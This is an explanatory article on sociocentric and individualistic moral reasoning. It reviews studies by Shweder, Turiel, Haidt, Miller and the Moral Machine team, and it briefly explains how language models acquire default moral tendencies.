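# Sociocentric and individualistic moral reasoning, and whether AI systems should follow different moral rules in different communities

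## What are sociocentric and individualistic moral reasoning?

Sociocentric moral reasoning starts from the needs of groups, such as a family or a village, and from the duties that go with a person's role in them. Individualistic moral reasoning starts from the rights, welfare and choices of individuals. Psychologists and anthropologists have used the contrast since the 1980s to describe how moral thinking varies between societies. People in very different societies now ask the same AI systems moral questions, so developers have to decide whether those systems should follow the same moral rules everywhere or different rules in different communities.

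Suppose a company abroad offers a woman a job she has wanted for years, but her parents are old and need daily care, and she is the child who lives nearby. Someone who reasons individualistically asks what she may choose. Her parents' needs count because they are people who would suffer from neglect, and any promises she has made them count too. But if she can arrange good care some other way, it is hard to see, on this view, why she would owe it to anyone to provide the care herself. Someone who reasons sociocentrically starts with the family and asks what a daughter owes at this point in her parents' lives, what each of the other family members should do, and how her leaving would affect their relationships. On this view, she might fail in her duty even if paid carers kept her parents just as safe, because the duty to care for them was hers.

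Either kind of reasoning can support either choice. An individualist may conclude that the daughter should stay, because her parents would suffer more from her absence than she would from losing a career. A sociocentric reasoner may conclude that she should go abroad, because a good daughter provides for her family and her wages would pay for her father's treatment. They differ in what they think needs justifying, which is any demand that she stay for the individualist and her leaving for the sociocentric reasoner.

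### Where the terms come from

In the early 1980s, the anthropologist Richard Shweder and the psychologist Edmund Bourne contrasted two conceptions of the person. In the "egocentric" conception, an individual is a self-contained whole and society exists to serve individuals' interests. ("Egocentric" does not mean selfish here.) In the "sociocentric" conception, who someone is depends largely on their social role. Shweder and Bourne's evidence included descriptions of acquaintances by 17 Americans in Chicago and 70 people in Bhubaneswar, in the east Indian state of Orissa. According to *Describing the social world* (Kashima, Kashima and colleagues, 2006), the Americans relied more on traits such as "friendly", while the Indians more often mentioned an occasion and a relationship, for example saying that a woman "brings cakes to my family on festival days".

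That is a narrow base for a claim about how whole cultures conceive of persons, and Kashima and colleagues tested a more mundane explanation, that English speakers favour adjectives whatever they are describing. They asked 60 Australian and 60 Korean students to describe either people, families or relationships. The Australians used more adjectives than the Koreans for all three, although the habit should have faded for families if it came from a special regard for the individual. This difference in language could account statistically for the difference in how often the two groups ascribed traits to individuals. Shweder and Bourne had compared different countries, so the result leaves open what the people in Bhubaneswar had in mind. Still, it suggests that how people describe their neighbours is weak evidence of what they think a person is, and even weaker evidence of how they reason about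 right and wrong.

In *The Righteous Mind*, the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt describes the moral version of the contrast in his account of Shweder's work, with "individualistic" in place of "egocentric". He writes that every society has to decide how to balance the needs of individuals against those of groups, and that there seem to be just two main answers. The sociocentric answer subordinates the needs of individuals to those of groups and institutions, while the individualistic answer makes society serve the individual. Haidt thinks that most societies have given the sociocentric answer, and that the individualistic one became a serious rival only in the Enlightenment.

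Haidt notes that European countries with generous welfare states do not count as sociocentric, because their safety nets protect individuals from misfortune. A society can therefore provide for people collectively without being sociocentric. In the daughter's case, a public nursing home is a collective institution that frees her to go. Haidt's word "subordinating" is also stronger than sociocentric reasoning requires, since a person can begin from the duties of family members and conclude that parents owe their daughter the chance to go.

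### Kohlberg's stages and Turiel's test

Shweder used the contrast to challenge two theories of how children come to know right from wrong. In 1987, he and two colleagues published a study of children and adults in Bhubaneswar and Chicago. One of its aims was to assess both theories, according to the summary of the version now online, Shweder (2012), *Culture and moral development*.

The older theory was Lawrence Kohlberg's. From the 1960s he presented children of various ages with dilemmas, the best known of which asks whether a man named Heinz should break into a drugstore to steal a drug that would save his dying wife. Kohlberg cared little whether a child said yes or no. He scored the reasons, and found that they moved through six stages, two at each of three levels:

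- At the pre-conventional level, young children judge an action by superficial features, such as whether an adult punished it.
- At the conventional level, which most children reach during elementary school, they judge it by its fit with the rules of their society, and they respect authority.
- At the post-conventional level, which many adolescents never reach, they judge the rules themselves by abstract principles, above all principles of justice.

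If the daughter says that she will stay because looking after parents is what daughters do, she appeals to a role and an expectation, and her answer sounds conventional. If she says that every person has a right to shape her own life, it sounds post-conventional. Shweder objected to this ranking. According to the textbook chapter *Cultural Contexts for Moralism and Its Applications*, from Maricopa Community Colleges, he believed that the model "unfairly judged sociocentric cultures" as less developed. The objection is stronger against how Kohlberg defined the top stages than against the idea of stages. Someone who has thought hard about gratitude and dependence, and defends filial duty on those grounds, is doing more than repeating a custom, but a scale that reserves its top stages for justice may not have a suitable stage for her reasoning.

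Kohlberg thought that a genuine understanding of moral obligation grows out of an understanding of convention. His former student Elliot Turiel found that children tell the two apart much earlier than Kohlberg believed. Turiel described a child who breaks a rule and then asked simple questions about it. In one story, a boy wears ordinary clothes to a school that requires a uniform. Most children say he was wrong, but children as young as five usually say it would be all right if the teacher allowed it, or at another school with no rule about uniforms. In another story, a girl pushes a boy off a swing because she wants to use it. Nearly all of the children say this would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it or the school had no rule against it. In this sense, a moral rule applies everywhere, whatever the authorities say, while a social convention applies only where people have adopted it.

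Role duties don't fit the test well. On the question about permission, many people would say that the daughter may go if her parents give her their blessing. But she owes the care to her parents, so they may be releasing her from a duty, much as a lender forgives a debt. Nobody concludes that repayment is a mere convention because lenders can forgive debts. The question about other places is also hard to apply. Haidt describes the Hua of New Guinea, who require boys to avoid a long list of foods in order to become men. He points out that Turiel would class these rules as conventions because the Hua do not expect men of other tribes to keep them, yet the Hua talked about the rules constantly and judged one another by them. A serious duty can apply in only one community if the role it belongs to exists only there.

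Turiel also had a view about which rules would pass. He held that moral rules concern "justice, rights, and welfare", and that children everywhere work them out from the discovery that harm is wrong. Shweder replied that the sharp line between morals and conventions is itself a product of individualistic societies, where any rule that restricts people without protecting somebody from harm is open to challenge. When Shweder took the method to India, he more or less kept the two questions without Turiel's view of the answers. According to Turiel's *Moral reasoning, cultural practices and social inequalities*, children form judgments about welfare, justice and rights, and also about social conventions and matters that are a person's own business. His theory therefore doesn't reduce the daughter's case to harm and rights, since her parents' need, the neighbours' expectations and her choice of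 career could each fall under a different heading.

Haidt (2008), in *Morality*, argues that psychologists looked for morality in harm and justice, and seldom in loyalty or duty, because of a story academics tell about the modern world, in which individuals throw off oppressive traditions. Jean Piaget, whose work Kohlberg extended, thought that adults could best help children's moral growth by getting out of the way. Haidt is persuasive about what the field neglected, but this history doesn't settle whether Turiel or Shweder is right, because a theory with a parochial origin can still be true.

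### The three ethics

Shweder and his colleagues later replaced the two-way contrast with three "ethics", each built on a different idea of what a person is. They identified these by analysing how Hindu Indians explained why various actions were right or wrong, using a statistical method that groups themes people tend to mention together. The first three columns below use definitions based on those in *The CAD Triad Hypothesis* (Rozin, Lowery and colleagues, 1999), and the last column applies them to the daughter.

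| Ethic | A person is | An action is wrong when | The daughter's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | an individual with preferences | it hurts someone or infringes his or her rights or freedom | Her parents may suffer; the career is hers to choose |
| Community | the holder of a position in a family or other group | someone fails in a duty to the group or its hierarchy | A daughter owes her parents care and respect |
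| Divinity | a creature with something of God within | it dishonours what is sacred, or pollutes or degrades someone | Care of one's parents is a sacred obligation |

Sociocentric reasoning is broader than the ethic of community. The ethics classify the reasons people give, while "sociocentric" describes reasoning that starts from the group's needs and roles, which people can defend with reasons of any kind. A family that wants its daughter to stay may tell her that it is her place, that God commands it and that her mother will be miserable without her. The last reason belongs to the ethic of autonomy because it concerns harm to a person. Similarly, the Hua food rules use the language of purity to prepare boys for a role in the group. A researcher who counted only talk of duty and hierarchy would miss much of this sociocentric reasoning. The ethic of divinity can also justify putting the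 group second, as when a man abandons his family to seek God alone in the forest.

Rozin and colleagues observe that most cultures show some trace of all three ethics but differ in how much weight they give each. They leave open whether moral concerns fall into the same three clusters everywhere, which is sensible because the clusters came from interviews with Hindus in India.

### Arguments, people and countries

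Writers use "sociocentric" and "individualistic" to describe a piece of reasoning, a person's general outlook or a whole country, which causes a good deal of confusion. A style of reasoning belongs to a particular argument, and one person can use both styles in an afternoon. *Moral Lives Across Cultures*, by Wainryb and Recchia, reviews studies in which North American children put personal choice first in some situations, and obligations to others or the goals of a group first in other situations. In Hong Kong, supposedly a collectivist setting, four- and six-year-olds thought some areas of life should be outside their parents' control.

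An outlook is a person's tendency across many such cases, which psychologists usually measure with questionnaire scales of individualism and collectivism. When researchers call a society collectivist or individualist, they are placing it on a scale by its members' average answers about group and self, so the label may not fit a particular member. In a study of white lies that Wainryb and Recchia describe, Chinese adolescents and adults judged lies told out of modesty more favorably than Americans did. Within each country, people who scored higher on collectivism and lower on individualism also tended to judge these lies more favorably. We therefore can't infer a woman's score from the fact that she is Chinese, or infer from her score how she would reason about a particular job offer. Some critics doubt that even the averages differ much between societies.

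### Two kinds of relativism

Descriptive relativism is the factual claim that societies differ in their basic moral beliefs. Researchers can test it with interviews, surveys and fieldwork, as long as they check that people disagree about morality and not merely about the facts of the case.

Metaethical relativism is the claim that moral statements are true or false only relative to a moral framework, such as a society's. On this view, "she ought to stay" could be true by the standards of her parents' village and false by the standards of the city where the job is, and there would be no further fact about which standards are right.

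Relativism is easy to confuse with the descriptive claim that cultures disagree about morality. The Maricopa Community Colleges chapter defines relativism as the notion that virtues are right or wrong only within a cultural perspective, then restates it, "in other words", as the point that one culture may accept what another forbids. The restatement is a much weaker claim. Someone can accept that societies have disagreed deeply about slavery and still hold that the societies that defended it were mistaken. Shweder's interviews, however one reads them, bear directly only on the descriptive claim.

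### How a language model comes to have moral defaults

A language model is an AI system that produces text, and familiar chatbots are built on such models. Its moral tendencies have roughly three sources. Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of web pages, books and other writing. The model picks up patterns in how people write about parents, careers and obligation, and languages and communities that have put more text online influence those patterns more.

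Developers then shape how the model behaves through post-training. For instance, they may ask people to rate alternative answers, or have another model judge answers against principles the developers wrote, and then adjust the model towards the answers that do well. The views of the raters and the company's staff influence the model at this stage, sometimes by design and sometimes without anyone noticing. The model can end up with a characteristic way of discussing filial duty even if nobody at the company has ever thought about it.

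The last source is instructions, which can come from the business that builds a service on the model or from the user. The business can give the model standing directions, and a user can add more, such as asking for the answer a Confucian teacher would give. A model's default is what it says or does when nobody has told it which community or values to follow. The daughter who types only "Should I take the job?" will get the default, so she will not have chosen whether the answer starts from her own wishes or her parents' needs.

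## Are duties to family and role moral requirements or personal choices?

The daughter with the job offer may ask for advice because she thinks the decision is hers, while some of her relatives may think there is little to decide. Since the 1980s, psychologists have tried to find out how common each attitude is by asking people about someone who neglects a duty. They have mainly asked whether other people may stop or punish this person, and whether the neglect would be wrong even in a country where it is common. Someone who answers yes to both questions treats the duty as a moral requirement, and someone who answers no to both treats it as a personal choice. Breaking a school's uniform rule gets a yes to the first question and a no to the second, because a teacher may enforce the rule but other schools manage without one. Someone can also think that neglect is wrong everywhere but that nobody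 else has a right to interfere.

### The widow who eats fish

In the 1987 study of Bhubaneswar and Chicago, Shweder and two colleagues, the anthropologist Manamohan Mahapatra and the psychologist Joan Miller, interviewed children aged five to thirteen and adults. The Indian families lived in an orthodox Hindu temple town and were either Brahmans, at the top of the caste order, or "Untouchables", at the bottom. The American families had a Jewish or Christian background and lived in Hyde Park, a secular university neighbourhood. Including both castes was a good idea because people at the bottom of a hierarchy have the most obvious reason to regard its rules as mere custom.

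After fieldwork in Bhubaneswar, the researchers chose 39 stories about people who break rules. Americans would recognise some of the offences, such as a father breaking a promise to his son, a passer-by ignoring an accident victim, or someone cutting in line for a film. Others are local to Bhubaneswar, such as an eldest son having his hair cut the day after his father dies, someone eating beef, or a widow eating fish. Participants judged how serious each offence was, whether people could change the rule, whether the act would be wrong without a rule against it, and whether the rule applied in other places.

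People in Bhubaneswar said that their community could not drop the rule about the widow's diet and that widows elsewhere should follow it too. They did not treat it as a convention like the school uniform, even though diets differ from place to place and she harms nobody. *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (Haidt, Koller and Dias, 1993) reports that in this study all of the Indian groups treated practices of this sort as universal moral obligations, whereas the Americans judged some of them to be social conventions. The Indian participants also considered many breaches that Turiel would have called conventional to be more serious than those he would have called moral. Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller concluded that people in Bhubaneswar made little or no use of the idea of a social convention, because they saw the social order itself as a moral order.

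The widow acquired the duty to give up fish when her husband died, without ever agreeing to it, just as a man has a duty to delay a haircut because he was born first. If their answers can be taken at face value, people in Bhubaneswar think a duty attached to a role can be as binding as the duty not to hurt others, whether or not the person has accepted it.

### A disagreement about morals or about fish?

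Turiel, Killen and Helwig replied in the same year that the answers may not show a difference in morality. People in Bhubaneswar believe that fish stimulates a woman's sexual appetite, and that a widow who eats it will act on her desires and offend her dead husband's spirit. The families in Hyde Park believed none of this, so in effect they were judging a different act. Both groups would presumably agree that it is wrong to insult one's husband. They might therefore share a morality centred on harm to others and disagree only about the effects of a widow eating fish.

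Two people can disagree in this way about a nurse who gives a patient a drug, if one thinks the drug is a cure and the other thinks it is a poison. Nobody would say they had different moral codes. If the disagreement about the widow is of this kind, it does not support descriptive relativism.

The reply is more convincing about the husband's spirit than about the widow's desires. If the dead can suffer from what their widows do, then a widow who eats fish harms someone, and an American who came to believe this might well condemn her too. But if people in Hyde Park became convinced that fish makes widows want to remarry, many of them would think this was the widow's own business, or even a good reason for her to eat it. Seeing her new desires as an insult to her husband requires believing that a wife's duties to him continue after his death, which is a moral belief about a role. The factual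 beliefs probably explain part of the condemnation, but people would still disagree about what widows owe their husbands even if they agreed about the food. Researchers could test this directly by asking people in Bhubaneswar whether widows could eat fish if it had no effect on anybody's desires.

Turiel, Killen and Helwig also criticised Shweder's method. In Turiel's own studies, North Americans regularly classed many rules as conventions, yet Shweder and his colleagues found few such judgments even in Hyde Park. Shweder's questions may have discouraged people in both Hyde Park and Bhubaneswar from calling anything a convention. If so, the near absence of such judgments in Bhubaneswar would be weak evidence of how people there reason. Other researchers had used Turiel's approach with children in Nigeria, Korea and the Virgin Islands, and these children did distinguish moral rules from conventions.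 However, those studies relied on clear cases such as hitting and dress codes, and, as Haidt and colleagues point out, none compared North American children directly with children elsewhere.

### Offensive acts without victims

Haidt and two psychologists in Brazil, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias, designed their study to answer both criticisms. They needed acts that people in Brazil and the United States would find equally offensive and that hurt nobody. If all morality concerns harm, rights or justice, then people everywhere should tolerate such acts, however unpleasant they find them. The researchers settled on five:

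- A woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the rags.
- A son promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week, then doesn't because he is busy.
- A family cooks and eats its dog after a car has killed it.
- A brother and sister kiss passionately in a secret hiding place.
- A man has sex with a dead chicken, then cooks it and eats it. (Only adults heard this one.)

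Three familiar stories served as comparisons: the girl who pushes a boy off a swing, the boy without a uniform, and a man who always eats with his hands. After each story, an interviewer asked whether the act was wrong and why, whether it hurt anyone, whether it would bother the participant to see it, and whether someone should stop or punish the person. Finally, the interviewer described two foreign countries, one where people often do this and one where they never do, and asked whether both customs were all right or one of them was bad.

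The 360 participants came from Recife, in the poor north-east of Brazil; Porto Alegre, in the country's wealthier and more European south; and Philadelphia. In each city, the researchers interviewed 60 adults aged 19 to 26 and 60 children aged 10 to 12. Half of each age group were well off and half were poor. The well-off adults were all university students. The poorer adults included maids and gardeners in Porto Alegre, people at a night school in Recife, and passers-by outside a McDonald's in West Philadelphia.

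The table shows the percentage of adults who condemned the acts, first across all five stories and then for the son's broken promise, the only story about a duty to a parent.

| Adults | Five acts: bad custom anywhere | Five acts: stop or punish | Broken promise: bad custom anywhere | Broken promise: stop or punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, poorer | 70% | 63% | 87% | 57% |
| Recife, students | 26% | 35% | 28% | 7% |
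| Porto Alegre, poorer | 64% | 57% | 53% | 23% |
| Porto Alegre, students | 29% | 34% | 23% | 7% |
| Philadelphia, poorer | 63% | 63% | 40% | 20% |
| Philadelphia, students | 14% | 19% | 20% | 3% |

The biggest differences are between classes. Across the five acts, poorer adults in Philadelphia were as willing to stop or punish people as poorer adults in Recife, and almost as likely to say that the custom would be bad anywhere. The students in Philadelphia disagreed sharply with people who lived a short walk from their campus. City had a weaker effect on adults. Those in Recife were more likely than those in Philadelphia to call the acts at least a little wrong. But of the two questions in the table, city made a clear difference only to the one about foreign countries, and only after the researchers excluded cases in which the participant thought the act was harmful or wasn't bothered by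 it. A researcher who compared students in Philadelphia with poorer people in Recife would have found a very large gap and might have attributed it to Brazilian culture.

The city mattered more among children than among adults. Private-school children in Recife said that 82% of the harmless acts would be bad customs anywhere, compared with 25% for private-school children in Philadelphia. The figures for public-school children were 93% in Recife and 72% in Philadelphia. Well-off Brazilians may become more tolerant as they grow up, perhaps at university, but each person was interviewed only once, so the study can't show whether they do. The adult results also can't separate the effects of class and education, because every well-off adult was a student.

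These differences do not come from different beliefs about harm. Adults mentioned some possible harm in 38% of cases, but it usually fell on the person who did the act, and they named another victim in only 13%. How often adults saw harm did not differ significantly by class or city. When the researchers kept only the cases that a participant had called both harmless and bothersome, poorer Philadelphians still condemned the custom regardless of country in 60% of their judgments, compared with 10% for the students. People in Philadelphia were more likely than the Brazilians to say that seeing these acts would bother them, but the students there mostly thought that being bothered by something did not entitle them to condemn it.

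So the claim that morality everywhere concerns only harm, rights and justice looks wrong, at least as a description of how people answer. Turiel and his colleagues may still be right about the widow, because people who condemn some acts without thinking of a victim can condemn others because they think of one. In the story of the broken promise, about one adult in ten named a victim other than the son, usually the spirit of his mother. These people were reasoning the way Turiel, Killen and Helwig suggested that people in Bhubaneswar do.

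Haidt and colleagues suggest that people may sometimes condemn an act first and look for a harm afterwards. One child who disapproved of the woman with the flag said, hesitantly, that the flag might clog the drain. The belief about fish and widows' appetites might have a similar origin, in which case it would result from the rule rather than explain it. This suspicion is reasonable, but an interview can't confirm it, because a sincere belief about harm may sound the same as an excuse invented on the spot.

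The study gives some support to the idea that convention matters less in some places. The researchers scored each person from 0 to 100 on how sharply their answers about foreign countries distinguished the push off the swing from the uniform and the table manners. Both groups of children in Philadelphia averaged over 55. Poorer children in Recife averaged 17, which was not reliably different from zero. Of these children, 87% thought it would be bad anywhere to ignore a school's uniform rule, even though the interviewers had first told all the children that some foreign customs are different and perfectly all right. Adults in Recife drew the distinction more clearly, averaging 40 and 45, so people there clearly had a notion of convention, though a weaker one than people in Philadelphia.

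The question about foreign countries may partly measure how willing people are to criticise foreigners. When asked about a country where pushing children off swings was the custom, a third of the students in Philadelphia and half of those in Recife would not call the custom bad. Yet every student in Philadelphia, and 80% of those in Recife, wanted someone to stop or punish the girl who did this in the story. Haidt and colleagues reply that the permissive groups still judged the swing case differently from the harmless acts. This is convincing for the students in Philadelphia, whose figures for the two differed by about 50 percentage points. The gap among students in Recife was only 24 points, so some of their apparent tolerance may have been politeness towards other nations.

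In Philadelphia, all the well-off participants were White, all the poorer ones were Black, and the two groups mostly belonged to different religions. In Porto Alegre, all the participants were White and nearly all were Catholic, but poorer adults still condemned the five acts about twice as often as students did. Race and religion therefore can't account for the whole effect of class.

### A promise to a dying mother

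The son's broken promise comes closest to the question of what the daughter owes her parents. Slightly more of the poorer adults in Recife said that breaking such a promise would be a bad custom anywhere than said the same of pushing a boy off a swing, so they clearly saw it as a moral matter. But people most often condemned the son because he broke his promise, an answer that Haidt and colleagues left unclassified because it was ambiguous. It might mean that people must keep their agreements, which an individualist can accept, that a son owes his mother obedience, or it might just repeat a rule that adults teach children. The daughter may have promised nothing, so a rule about promises would not settle her case.

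The story also shows that people can consider a duty morally required and still leave the choice to the individual. Across all six groups of adults, 42% thought breaking such a promise would be a bad custom anywhere, but only 20% would stop or punish the son, so some must have thought that he had done wrong but that the decision was his. Joan Miller and her colleague Luthar had already described this attitude, which Haidt and colleagues call "personal-morality". A parent with this attitude could tell the daughter that she ought to stay and still help her leave.

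The groups differed more clearly in their reasons than in their verdicts. Across the five stories, 59% of the explanations from students in Philadelphia appealed to the ethic of autonomy and 11% to the ethic of community. For poorer adults in the same city, the figures were 16% and 31%. Poorer adults in Recife often gave no further reason, and 21% of their explanations just restated the rule, as in "Because it's wrong to eat your dog". A person who answers like this might have no deeper reason, or might find the question odd.

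### Whom must one help, and when?

The dispute over the widow depended on an act whose effects were open to doubt. Joan Miller avoided much of this problem by asking about people who fail to help someone in need. Her stories stated how serious the need was, so nobody had to guess whether there was a victim. Miller, Bersoff and Harwood (1990), in *Perceptions of social responsibilities in India and in the United States*, gave such stories to 400 Indian and American adults and children. The need was life-threatening, moderately serious or minor. The person who failed to help was a parent of the one in need for a third of the participants, a best friend for another third, and a stranger for the rest.

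This design gives nine situations. The table shows who tended to see the failure to help as a moral matter.

| Need | Parent fails to help child | Best friend fails to help | Stranger fails to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-threatening | Indians and Americans | Indians and Americans | Indians and Americans |
| Moderately serious | Indians and Americans | Indians only | Indians only |
| Minor | Indians only | Indians only | Indians only |

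Americans and Indians agreed in four of the nine situations. When a life was at stake, Americans thought morality required help even for a stranger. They also recognised one duty that depended on a role: they treated a parent's failure to meet a child's moderately serious need as a moral matter, but tended not to judge a friend in the same way. In the other five situations, Americans tended to see helping as a personal choice, while Indians saw it as a moral duty.

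Indians tended to see a moral failure even when someone would not help a stranger with a minor need. This counts against reading their view as a collectivist society's loyalty to its own members, which would predict strict duties within the family and much weaker ones outside it. Miller and colleagues describe the Indian view as a broader and more stringent conception of social responsibility. An account of sociocentric reasoning that covered only the family would miss that breadth, which matters as much as the strictness.

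The American answer about parents is harder to interpret. It may show that Americans accept some duties because of a role. But parents usually choose to have children, and children depend on them entirely, so an individualist can explain the duty without appealing to the role. A child's duty to an ageing parent would be a better test, because nobody chooses their parents. That is the daughter's case, and none of the nine situations covers it. Americans who think her mother had to look after her might still believe she is free to go.

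Stating the need also does not remove every disagreement about facts. A moderately serious need may seem more urgent to someone who assumes that no insurance or public service will meet it. Turiel could therefore say that Indians and Americans were again imagining different situations. This objection has some force for the middle row, but much less for the bottom row, where the need was minor and Indians still saw a duty.

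### When helping a friend means stealing

People may accept a duty and still think that almost any other consideration outweighs it. In 1992, Miller and Bersoff studied how much weight Indians and Americans give to duties to friends and relatives when these conflict with rules of justice. In one of their dilemmas, as told in *Culture and Unmerited Authorship Credit*, a man taking a ring to a friend's wedding loses his train ticket. After trying everything else he can think of, he can either steal a ticket from a rich man and deliver the ring, or miss the train and fail his friend.

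Theft is one of Turiel's standard examples of a moral offence. If helping a friend were a personal choice, like going fishing, delivering the ring would do little to justify stealing a ticket. Someone who says that the man should steal the ticket must therefore think that his friend has a serious claim on him. Indians gave more weight to the relationship than Americans did.

These answers show which duty people put first, so we can't infer from them that Americans saw no duty to the friend. An American who says the man should miss the train may feel that the man is failing at something important but believe that theft is worse. Other features of the story could also have influenced the answers. People may differ in how much they mind a theft from a rich victim who will hardly notice it, and in how badly they think a wedding will go without the ring.

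A less flattering explanation is that people protect friendships because losing them would hurt their own interests. *Culture and Unmerited Authorship Credit* contrasts Japan and the United States in "relational mobility", or how easily people can leave an unsatisfying relationship and find a new one. Where mobility is low, an offended friend or colleague is hard to replace, so people worry more about giving offence. If this held for the Indians in Miller and Bersoff's study, some of them may have considered what the man stood to lose as well as what he owed. But low mobility might also explain why a strong moral duty between friends developed there, because people who can't easily replace one another have good reason to treat reliability as more than a personal preference.

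### Does reasoning from relationships count as less mature?

On Kohlberg's scale, a person who would take the ticket because a friend was counting on him may score lower than one who cites a principle of justice. *Culture and the quest for universal principles in moral reasoning* (Sachdeva, Singh and Medin, 2011) reviews evidence that this ranking partly reflects where Kohlberg worked. In 1985, John Snarey examined studies from 27 cultural groups and found no post-conventional reasoning in any of the eight traditional tribal or village societies among them. In Ladakh, in northern India, Buddhist monks scored lower than laypeople. Monks devote their lives to moral discipline, so their lower scores are more likely to reflect a scoring system that didn't properly account for their ideas about cooperation and nonviolence than a poorer understanding of morality.

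In a study from Taiwan, participants' scores could change depending on whether they considered a dilemma as a son or as a father. If sons and fathers owe each other different things, a person ought to reason differently in each role. The daughter, for example, might believe without contradiction that she must offer to stay and that her parents must tell her to go. On a theory of abstract principles, however, the change in scores looks like inconsistency or a flaw in the measurement.

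Americans also reason from relationships. The psychologist Carol Gilligan compared two children's answers to Kohlberg's story of Heinz and the drug. Jake was certain that Heinz should steal the drug, because life matters more than anything else. Amy considered what his wife's survival meant to Heinz, and added that she might think differently in another context. Sachdeva and colleagues note that Kohlberg's model would place Amy at a conventional stage at best, although her reasoning seems more complex than that. Gilligan saw the contrast between the children as a difference between men and women. Whether or not Gilligan was right, Amy's answer shows that people in an individualist society can base moral judgments on what particular people mean to each other.

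### Is a duty a burden?

*A Cultural Psychology of Agency*, a later review of Miller's research, reports that Americans associated greater satisfaction with acting autonomously than with acting to fulfil social expectations, while Indians associated high levels of satisfaction with both. This gives some reason to doubt that the Indian participants fulfilled duties reluctantly, under social pressure, and would welcome the freedom that Americans claimed.

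Indians seem to have found less conflict between expectation and autonomy. They did not prefer expectation, which is what a simple contrast between collectivist and individualist societies might lead one to guess. A woman may help her father both because a daughter should and because she wants to be that sort of daughter, in which case duty and choice might not be separate motives for her.

The review also reports that Americans, Indians and Japanese differ in how much they rely on communal norms or on norms of reciprocal exchange when they support one another in everyday life. Under a communal norm, people help because someone needs it. Under an exchange norm, the person who receives help owes something in return, and both sides keep some track of what they have given and received. This difference could affect how a duty feels. A daughter who thinks in terms of exchange may see years of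 caring for her parents as a return for her upbringing, and wonder when she will have done enough. If she thinks in communal terms, she isn't trying to return anything, which may make the care easier to give but also harder to stop.

Satisfaction, however, is weak evidence about whether a duty is fair. People who have little prospect of changing what others expect of them may come to want it, and a widow might take real pride in a diet that she would never have chosen. Americans learn their attitudes too, so their preference for autonomy does not prove that expectations are oppressive. But Miller's result does show that we cannot assume a person would rather not do something just because others expect it of her. The daughter who stays at home may be giving up something she wanted, or doing what she wanted all along, and an adviser cannot tell which from her family's expectations alone.

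## Do societies judge harm and sacrifice differently?

In Miller's stories about people who fail to help, Indians and Americans agreed about parents, friends and strangers alike only when someone's life was in danger. Societies could still disagree about sacrificing one person to save another, which those stories did not involve. Psychologists have since put that harder problem to people in more than a hundred countries, usually as an imaginary accident. They have also asked whether harm is less wrong when it is unintended.

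### Whom should a self-driving car spare?

In June 2016, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere launched the Moral Machine, an online game about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. Players see two pictures, one of the car staying on course and one of it swerving, and click on the outcome they prefer. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the car's three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by more than two million people in 233 countries and territories.

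A session has 13 accidents. One is entirely random, and the other 12 test six attributes, with two accidents for each: age, sex, fitness, social status, number, and whether the victims are people or pets. In all 12, the software also randomizes who will die if the car stays on course, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. This keeps these factors from being correlated with the attributes. If elderly pedestrians had jaywalked more often than young ones, for example, a player who punished jaywalking would have seemed to dislike the old.

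For each attribute, the researchers calculated how much the probability of being spared changes when that attribute changes, averaged over all the others. In an invented example where only age and legal crossing vary, players save the young group 90 times in 100 when it is crossing legally and 60 times in 100 when it is jaywalking, an average of 75. They save the older group the other 25 times, so the score for age is 0.75 minus 0.25, or 0.50. The real worldwide score for age was 0.49. The same score could arise if half the players always saved the young and the other half tossed a coin, so it doesn't show that most players would save a child three times in four.

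Across the world, the strongest preferences were for saving people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. (Germany's official 2017 guidelines forbid cars to choose between people by age.) The characters players spared most often were a baby, a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman. Players had weaker preferences for women over men, the fit over the unfit, people of higher status over those of lower status, and pedestrians crossing legally over jaywalkers.

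Almost half a million players answered questions about their age, education, sex, income, politics and religion. None of these had a sizable effect on any preference, and none reversed one. Men and women both favoured saving women, for example. This is surprising because in Haidt's interviews in Brazil and Philadelphia, class mattered more than city among adults. Perhaps class affects what people think of eating a dog more than whom they would save from a car. Or perhaps the poorer people who choose to play a game about driverless cars are much like the richer people who do.

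### Three clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues used a statistical method to sort the 130 countries with at least 100 players into three clusters, each with similar preferences. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with a history of French influence. The preferences for the young and for people of higher status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern. Southern players also had a weaker preference than others for saving people over pets, and a strong preference for women and for the fit. The preference for people crossing legally hardly differed between clusters.

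These clusters would be hard to read as a division between sociocentric and individualistic morality, since they group Japan with Saudi Arabia and France with Bolivia, and neither pair shares much of a tradition about roles and duties. The method also puts all nine preferences on a common scale before comparing countries, so a preference that barely differs between countries can count as much as one that differs a great deal. The smallest national sample had 101 players, who would have judged a total of about 200 dilemmas about age if each had played a single session.

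The researchers tested the contrast more directly by comparing players' preferences with published individualism scores for 87 countries. Players in individualist countries had stronger preferences than those in collectivist countries both for saving the greater number and for saving the young.

Awad and colleagues suggest that players in collectivist countries had a weaker preference for saving the young because their cultures respect older members of the community. This is plausible, and it would be a sociocentric reason, because it depends on a person's place in the group. They also suggest that players in individualistic countries had a stronger preference for saving more people because their cultures emphasise the distinctive value of each person. This explanation is less convincing. Someone who thinks every life has its own value may want to save as many as possible, but may equally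 object to adding lives up. Someone who puts the group first might also want to save the most people, because the group needs them, so the opposite result would have been just as easy to explain. Players only clicked on pictures, so nobody knows their reasons.

Other features of countries predicted the answers. Players were harsher on jaywalkers where the rule of law was stronger and people were richer, and gave more weight to social status where incomes were more unequal. The researchers report that their results hold after adjusting for several possible confounders, but do not claim to have found the causes.

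### What a click can't show

Because people chose whether to play, the samples may not match national populations. Awad and colleagues accept this, and suggest that the players resemble the internet users who would be the first to buy driverless cars. They also point out that the more a country differed from the United States on the World Values Survey, a repeated international survey of beliefs and values, the more its players' choices differed from those of Americans, with a correlation of 0.49. This is good evidence that the game detects real differences between countries, but it can't show that the size of those differences is right. In a poor country the players may be unusually well educated and familiar with foreign ideas, in which case the game would understate how far that country differs from richer ones.

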